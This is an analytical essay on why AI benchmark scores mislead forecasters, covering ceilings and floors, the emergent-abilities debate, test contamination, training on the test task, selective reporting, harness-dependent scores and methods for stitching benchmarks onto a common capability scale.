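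Some of this apparent limit on what the models could do may have come from the errors that Epoch AI later found. If a problem's answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong on every attempt, so repeated runs can't distinguish problems that are too hard from problems that are flawed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the correction raised scores across the board but barely changed the ranking of models. The errors would therefore have mattered little to a buyer choosing between two models, but more to a forecaster, because a curve that assumes a ceiling of 100% gives a wrong estimate of how far scores can still rise. Hard tests are probably the most exposed to this problem, because few people can check the answers and, while models fail most of the questions, one more failure gives nobody a reason to suspect the answer key.

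### Why the floor is worse for forecasters

When a score is near the floor, forecasters have almost no information about when it will rise, which is usually what they want to know. A score near the ceiling at least shows that AI systems had reached that level by a certain date.

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score 0 out of 300 about 74% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, it will do so about 97% of the time, and even at 1%, about 5% of the time. On the S-shaped curve, success rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% lie 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 steps below the midpoint of 50%. At one step a year, a model would take about five, seven or nine years to reach 50% from these rates. A score of zero is consistent with all three, and also with a model that is not on the curve at all.

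Guessing also makes scores near the floor hard to interpret. On a 300-question test with four options per question, pure guessing gives 25% on average, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a model's score of 28% could reflect either learning or luck.

A score at the floor can mislead experts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later scored well above chance without that change. GPT-3's developers could not tell from its score whether the approach was wrong or the model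 was too small.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Word in Context was one of many cases that Wei and colleagues collected. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as Google's LaMDA models did at 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored about as well as random guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. If abilities do arrive this way, no analysis of scores at the floor can forecast them.

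A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the score is

score ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer:

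| Accuracy per token | Answers fully right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

At 50% per token, the model would get only one answer in a thousand fully right. Improving from 50% to 80% is a great deal of learning, but it moves the score by about 11 points, whereas improving from 80% to 99% moves it by 79. (Token errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.)

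Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved exact matching or multiple-choice grading, both of which are all-or-nothing. That percentage is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because it also depends on how often researchers used each grading rule. But when they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives each option, the jumps disappeared.

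Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answer even while their scores stayed at chance. But they called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. The steady improvement also did not indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise.

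Later critics looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct answer. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only after the model's training error fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists further tasks on which scores still jump, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticizes a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the total gain by a typical step between models. The formula gives a value of 8.5 for four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the score jumps 70 points at the last step.

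A different explanation for sudden jumps is luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to add longer numbers than those in training. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models mostly grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

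Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on data that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about whether small models learn the format than about what they know.

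Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability that small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, gave the right next token in simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. That probability stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one, settled into a useful pattern. Copying the patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

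This is good evidence of an abrupt change that no scoring rule created. But it concerns small models learning individual questions during training, whereas the original dispute was about how scores on whole benchmarks change as models get larger. A model's score on a benchmark with many questions can rise smoothly even if the model learns to answer each one abruptly.

The dispute is not settled. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checks for any new claim: use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' warning that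 a run of zero scores is not evidence that models have stopped improving still holds for forecasters. The later work adds that a better metric won't always reveal a smooth trend.

### Stretching the ends of the scale

The simplest remedy is to undo the S-shaped curve. The logit does this:

logit = ln(score / (1 − score))

The logit transform converts scores of 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98% into roughly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a straight line through the transformed scores can continue without implying a score above 100%.

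Ho and colleagues partly tested how much this recovers by using the logit of models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond to predict the same models' time horizons. On models held back for checking, the logit accounted for 75% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 85% for their combined score from many benchmarks. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, however, the median was 62%, and two, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, did worse than predicting the average.

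The logit can't recover information that the test didn't capture. A score of 0% becomes minus infinity and 100% becomes plus infinity. Close to either end, the transformation magnifies luck, so one lucky answer can look like substantial progress. On the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which has 41 private problems, a model that improves from 20 right answers to 21 gains 0.10 on the logit scale, while one that improves from 39 to 40 gains 0.72.

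A mistaken ceiling does more subtle damage. Suppose that errors in the key limit the score to 90%, and that models move from three steps above the test's difficulty to four. Their scores rise from 86% to 88%, and the ordinary logit rises by 0.24 when it should rise by 1. Progress appears to have slowed to a quarter of its true rate. A corrected formula would fix this:

adjusted logit = ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

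The floor is easy to calculate for a multiple-choice test. A benchmark's ceiling is known only after someone has audited its answers, which took until 2026 for FrontierMath.

### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Partial credit can reveal improvement that is too small to lift a score off its floor. If a model goes from five wrong tokens per answer to two, counting wrong tokens shows the improvement, even though the share of perfect answers barely changes. This works best when an answer has parts that can be right or wrong separately. On FrontierMath, a model submits one final answer, which has no such parts to score.

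On multiple-choice tests, a continuous score may not help much. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) checked how closely models' results on individual questions followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the raw probability of the right answer followed compute closely for about 90% of questions. Any multiple-choice score must compare that probability with those of the other options, and once the researchers did this, the figure fell to about 40%. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not bring it back up. The probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow, and a forecast has to predict those as well.

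Partial credit also changes what is measured. A half-right program may be useless to the person who ordered it, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, rejected substitute metrics because they can't be used to explain when the share of fully correct answers will rise. They counted only fully correct answers and let each model try each question up to about 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt 50,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 50,000. An estimate from one or two successes is rough, so the method depends on averaging over many questions.

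With this method Hu and colleagues found steady improvement in small models that ordinary tests would have scored at zero. They extrapolated from smaller models to predict the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a programming test to within 0.05%. For a forecaster this is the most useful of the remedies for the floor, because it measures progress before ordinary tests can detect it. But the method does not work for tests on which guessing earns points, and performance on some tasks accelerated in a way that their standard formula could not fit. Predicting across a few sizes of small model is also much easier than forecasting over decades.

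### Tests that span many difficulties

A test can have a wider useful range if its questions run from very easy to very hard, which gives the S-shaped curve a gentler slope. With a = 1, a model needs about six steps to go from 5% to 95%, and with a = 0.5 it needs about twelve. But the gentler slope also makes the test less precise. One step up from the midpoint adds 12 percentage points instead of 23, so the test needs more questions to detect the same difference between two models. A strong enough model will still reach the top of the wider range.

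Researchers can also get a wide range by combining separate benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues did, but the hardest benchmarks still have a floor. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks somewhat, because few models had yet done well on them and most of the results lay on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who uses such a fit to predict when models will do well on those benchmarks will tend to predict too late a date.

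## Test questions in the training data, and training for the test

A benchmark can also mislead in the middle of its range, where neither the ceiling nor the floor matters, because a model's score may be higher than its ability warrants. Critics often put this down to contamination, but there are four ways to raise a score, with different effects on a forecast:

| Practice | What happens | Would the score hold up on new questions of the same kind? |
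|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage | the training data include test questions or answers word for word | usually not |
| Leakage of paraphrases | the training data include reworded questions, or problems with the same solution | sometimes |
| Training on the test task | the developer trains the model on the kind of question in the test, but not on the questions themselves | yes |
| Selective reporting | the developer tests many versions or runs and publishes the best result | usually not |

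A score is false if the same model would do worse on new questions of the same kind. Verbatim leakage and selective reporting can make a score false. Training on the test task doesn't make it false, because the model can answer such questions, but it does narrow what the score means. A model trained on four-option exams may improve at them without getting better at answering questions that don't list the options. Training on paraphrased test questions can have either effect, making the score false or narrowing what it means.

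According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), test questions can reach the training data through a benchmark's own files or through blog posts and teaching materials, and some developers include them on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question may remain and still point to the answer.

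### What inflation does to a trend

The measured score is the true score plus some inflation. Constant inflation makes the trend line too high but doesn't change its slope. Growing inflation makes progress look faster than it is, and shrinking inflation, for instance because developers filter their data better, makes it look slower.

These invented scores show the difference for models that really improve by 10 points a year:

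| | True score | Constant inflation of 8 points | Inflation growing by 4 points a year | One-off inflation of 12 points from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Year 2 | 30% | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| Year 3 | 40% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| Year 4 | 50% | 58% | 62% | 62% |
| Slope of fitted line, points a year | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14.8 |
| Line reaches 90% in year | 8 | 7.2 | 6 | 5.8 |

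Constant inflation brings the forecast date forward by 0.8 years, however distant the target is. If inflation grows, the error is larger for more distant targets. On a scale with no ceiling, a target that models would actually reach 20 years after year 1 would appear to be 14.3 years away. The last column shows that a single change in training practice can distort a short series as much as steady growth in inflation does.

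Leakage rarely adds the same number of points to every model, however. Suppose that a share f of the questions has leaked, that models always get those right, and that they get a share s of the others right:

measured score = f + (1 − f) × s

If 10% of the questions have leaked, a model with a true score of 30% gets 37%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 91%. The inflation falls from 7 points to 1 because the stronger model could have answered most of the leaked questions anyway. A real gain of 60 points appears as a gain of 54, so a fixed amount of leakage can make progress look slower.

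### New questions for an old test

The most direct check for false scores is to write new questions and see whether models do worse on them. OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, in 2021, and by mid-2024 the top models' reported scores were above 95%. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, and initially kept it private. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model.

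This only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Even so, the worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new questions, but the leading models' scores dropped little or not at all. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers.

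Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also predicts the second explanation. For a forecaster who follows only the best models, leakage had done little harm to GSM8K scores by 2024, although scores of 95% leave little room for visible inflation.

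The researchers also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign more to text they were trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign it more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, but its scores barely fell. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leakage was probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

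### The same preparation for every model

If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar word problems, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k will both rise, so new questions can't detect training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave every model the same preparation instead. They took 56 base models, which have had only their initial training, and divided them at November 2023. Around then, developers had begun to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into initial training, or choosing the mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. For each test, the researchers fitted this formula:

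accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. α is how much accuracy rises for each unit of log C beyond c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

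This result alone does not prove that the newer models had merely practised for the test. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so it could have removed a real advantage. An experiment with question formats is stronger evidence. The usual versions of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, don't show the model a list of options, and the score depends on which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on these versions, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test disappeared. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

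A trend fitted across both groups of models therefore includes a one-off inflation similar to the one in the table. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score available at each amount of compute, with one curve for models from before November 2023 and another for later models. When the models were equally prepared for the test, the area between the curves shrank to a sixth of its original size, so the same inflation can enter estimates of algorithmic progress.

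Training for a test also affects when models begin to score above chance. Older models reached that point on MMLU at about 10^22 FLOP, but after training on 64,000 practice examples they reached it at about 6 × 10^20, or about 17 times less compute. A forecaster waiting for scores to rise could mistake the effect of a change in training data for a new ability.

The researchers needed models they could retrain, and none of the 56 had more than 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the best closed models.

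### Two coding benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI curated in 2024, had both leaked answers and faulty tests. Its 500 problems come from bug reports and other issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed code satisfies hidden tests. But the projects and their original fixes are public.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for 15 turns: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID to do so. (GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model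 to check that it hadn't given too much away.)

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults. Most of these faults were tests that required details missing from the problem description, or checked for features outside it. The engineers looked only at problems that models often failed, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of all 500. If correct solutions could never pass those 82, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the top score at the time was 80.9%.

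Leaked answers can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from the project's release notes and correctly named the software version that introduced the parameter. On a task like this, a model that remembers the project's history can score higher than one that is better at programming.

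OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training. OpenAI showed that this exposure had happened and could raise scores, but did not estimate how many points it had added to any score, so forecasters can't subtract its effect from the trend.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of leakage there, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, this time because of faulty tasks rather than leakage. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249.

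If no model could pass any of those 200 tasks, the best possible score would be 73%, less than the best model achieved. Some of the broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Even if models could pass all of those, the limit would be about 75% to 77%, depending on the review used, so models must have passed some tasks with other faults. They may have worked out the missing details from nearby code, guessed them or remembered them. The 57-point rise therefore includes an unknown number of passes that are weak evidence of coding ability.

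### Paraphrases that filters miss

Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by searching for strings of text that also appear in the test. Such searches miss semantic duplicates, which are differently worded problems that teach a model everything it needs to solve a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. Software picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged which of them were duplicates.

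The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the initial training data. It turned up duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming-contest site CodeForces. All the standard filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although the Olmo team had filtered its data. (The team has since fixed this.)

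Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half to measure the effect on scores. Its score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, while its score on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed flat. This suggests that the gain extended to unseen MuSR questions but not beyond MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, so that test could have been too hard to show some wider improvement.

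Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised the model's score on unseen MBPP problems from 46% to 54% and its score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model had learned something broader than the answers to those problems. Training on duplicates of ZebraLogic problems hardly helped.

The MuSR result makes it harder to tell leakage from training on the test task. If someone wrote new MuSR questions the way Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, the model would probably do well on them too, so the check would show no problem.

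In a more realistic experiment, the researchers put 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 training examples, four for each question in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. But the rate of four in 10,000 came from MBPP, and the researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The experiment shows that a realistic number of duplicates per question can inflate a score by this much, but it didn't measure how inflated the best models' scores are.

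Training sets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores have risen partly because the training data contains more and more duplicates of test questions. This is the study's most important claim for forecasters, since a growing number of duplicates would exaggerate the rate of progress. But the researchers searched the training data of only one model, so they could not test whether the number had grown.

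Researchers also look for leakage by rewording questions, but this can give false alarms. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer the original question correctly but fail a paraphrase, as one would expect if they had memorised the original. It also reports many cases in which they fail the original but answer the paraphrase correctly. Memorisation can't explain those cases, so researchers need to count changes in both directions.

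### The best of many tries

Selective reporting can inflate scores without any leakage. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, and their scores differ only by luck. On average, the best of three will score about 0.85 standard deviations above the true level, and the best of 27 about two. The inflation stays roughly constant if developers keep testing the same number of versions, but grows, though ever more slowly, if they test more each year.

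Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site let some developers withhold scores, and the version on the leaderboard did not have to be the one that the public could use. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality as well as luck, so two standard deviations is not an estimate of its advantage. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

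### What new and private questions can fix

Models often keep their places when the questions change, which is one defence of benchmarks, and GSM1k offers some support for it. Scores dropped by up to 8%, and by almost nothing among the leading models, so models that were far apart on GSM8K would generally stay in the same order. But the order changes much more when every model gets the same preparation for the test. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. A stable ranking also doesn't show how much the best models have improved.

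Researchers can also keep the questions private or replace them regularly. Sarma and colleagues recommend both, including tests with new questions every month. These measures reduce leakage but don't rule it out. To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that ran the models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also warns that anyone who tests repeatedly against the same hidden questions can gain information from the results. Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over many years, because each new set has to be as hard as the last. If each yearly edition were easier than the one before by enough to add one point to scores, the measured slope would be one point a year too steep.

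Neither measure stops developers from preparing for the kind of question a test contains. They can usually learn a private test's subject and format, and a new edition has to resemble the old one if the scores are to be comparable. Chatbot Arena constantly receives new prompts from its users, yet Singh and colleagues found that training on its data still helped. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such preparation may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no sign, in their small sample, that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones.

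Developers can prepare a model in this way and still be careful about leakage. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. It checks for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A check like this can keep the test questions out of the training data, but the model still gets plenty of practice at command-line work.

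Training for the test may be what users want. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may prefer to cover all common tasks in training rather than build models that cope with unfamiliar ones. If a score rose because developers trained models to fix bugs, a forecaster can still use it to predict when AI will fix routine bugs. But the score is suitable for forecasting general ability only if every model in the series had the same preparation. To meet that condition, researchers would have to retrain all the models, including closed and discontinued ones, and find enough practice data for each task.

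## The lack of a common scale across tests

Two models that each score 70%, but on different tests, may be years apart in ability. Scores can rank models that took the same test, but they have no common unit across tests. A forecaster therefore can't use them to compare two models that never took the same test, or to extend an old test's trend line with results from its replacement.

Even within one test, the gap between two scores depends on which questions the designers chose. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80. The designers then add 100 questions so easy that both models get them all right. The scores become 70% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, even though the models and their order have not changed.

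Adding up gains from different tests makes even less sense. If scores rise from 20% to 90% on an old test and then from 5% to 60% on its harder successor, the gains total 125 percentage points. That total doesn't measure anything, and it would have been different if either test had used different questions.

Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale meant to allow comparison across tests. Both scales depend on models' results on individual tasks or tests, and those results can change a great deal with testing conditions.

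### Two scores for one model on one test

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test measures how efficiently a model, compared with people, solves turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The two scores were obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, carries out the actions it chooses, and controls what it can remember.

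ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
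|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's worst result with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. Reasoning effort on this test seems to matter enormously to a reader who sees only the middle column, and hardly at all to one who sees only the right-hand column.

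OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. With the official harness, the model had to work out the game afresh before every action, and once the record grew too long, it could no longer see its oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims an even larger effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% with Strands' software against a published score of 30.16%.

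News coverage of Astra shows how easily the lack of a common scale can distort a trend. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gain is 55 points.

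ARC Prize now reports scores from both a Standard harness, which compares models under the same conditions, and a Provider Adapter, which shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Forecasters can't safely rely on either kind of score to track progress over decades. Developers change how their models work, so a fixed harness may suit later models less and less. If each model gets the harness that suits it best, the trend also includes progress in harnesses.

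More ordinary tests have the same problem. Epoch AI describes a case in which its 16 runs averaged 55%, which did not match the published result. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because the people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompts or how much randomness they allowed in the answers.

### How stitching works

Ho and colleagues link tests using models that were evaluated on more than one of them. Their method uses the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's slope.

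Take two tests with a slope of 1, test A with difficulty 0 and test B with difficulty 2. The formula gives these scores:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with capability 3 | 95% | 73% |

A score of 73% corresponds to a capability of 1 on test A but 3 on test B. Raising capability from 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points to the score on test A and 46 on test B.

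In practice, researchers know only the scores and have to work backwards from them. Suppose for simplicity that they know both slopes are 1. The weaker model's 73% puts it one unit above test A's difficulty, and its 27% puts it one unit below test B's, so test B must be two units harder than test A. Researchers can then compare models that have no test in common. A model that took only test A and scored 73% is two units behind a model that took only test B and scored 73%.

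The formula can put tests A and B directly on a common scale only if at least one model took both. Without such a model, the researchers could add five units to test B's difficulty and to the capability of every model that took it, and the formula would predict the same scores. Test B can also connect A with a third test, C, if some models took A and B and others took B and C. But each link adds error, and a comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra depends on many links.

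Even with plenty of shared models, the data can't determine where the scale's zero point is or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the units by fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

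The zero is therefore a convention, like 0 °C, and a model with a capability of 2 is not twice as capable as a model with a capability of 1. The zero is also not very informative, because the formula predicts that a model with a capability of 0 will score 50% on WinoGrande, about the same as a model that guesses between the two options for each question.

### What the stitched scale showed

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models would add little information about how the benchmarks compare. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They had about 250 numbers to estimate,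 with roughly five scores for each.

These are some of the resulting capabilities:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 |

The models' ranking broadly matches users' experience of them. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On a test with a slope of 1, a year's gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 63%. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at that rate.

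With a long series, researchers can also test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues' best fit has a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. They also tried the procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The result is a good reason to look for other evidence of an acceleration, but weak evidence by itself.

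### When one number is not enough

Stitching assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. If that were true, a model that beat another on one test would beat it on every test, apart from luck. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

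They also describe a separate analysis of nearly the same data, in which Greg Burnham found that two numbers account for most of the variation in scores. One is close to general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

A single number is still a good summary if the exceptions are small, and they mostly are. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted curves accounted for 81% of the variation in scores. But because there are exceptions, the choice of tests affects where models rank. If researchers add coding tests over the years, models that specialise in coding will rise on the scale, and a shift in what developers work on could look like a change in the speed of progress.

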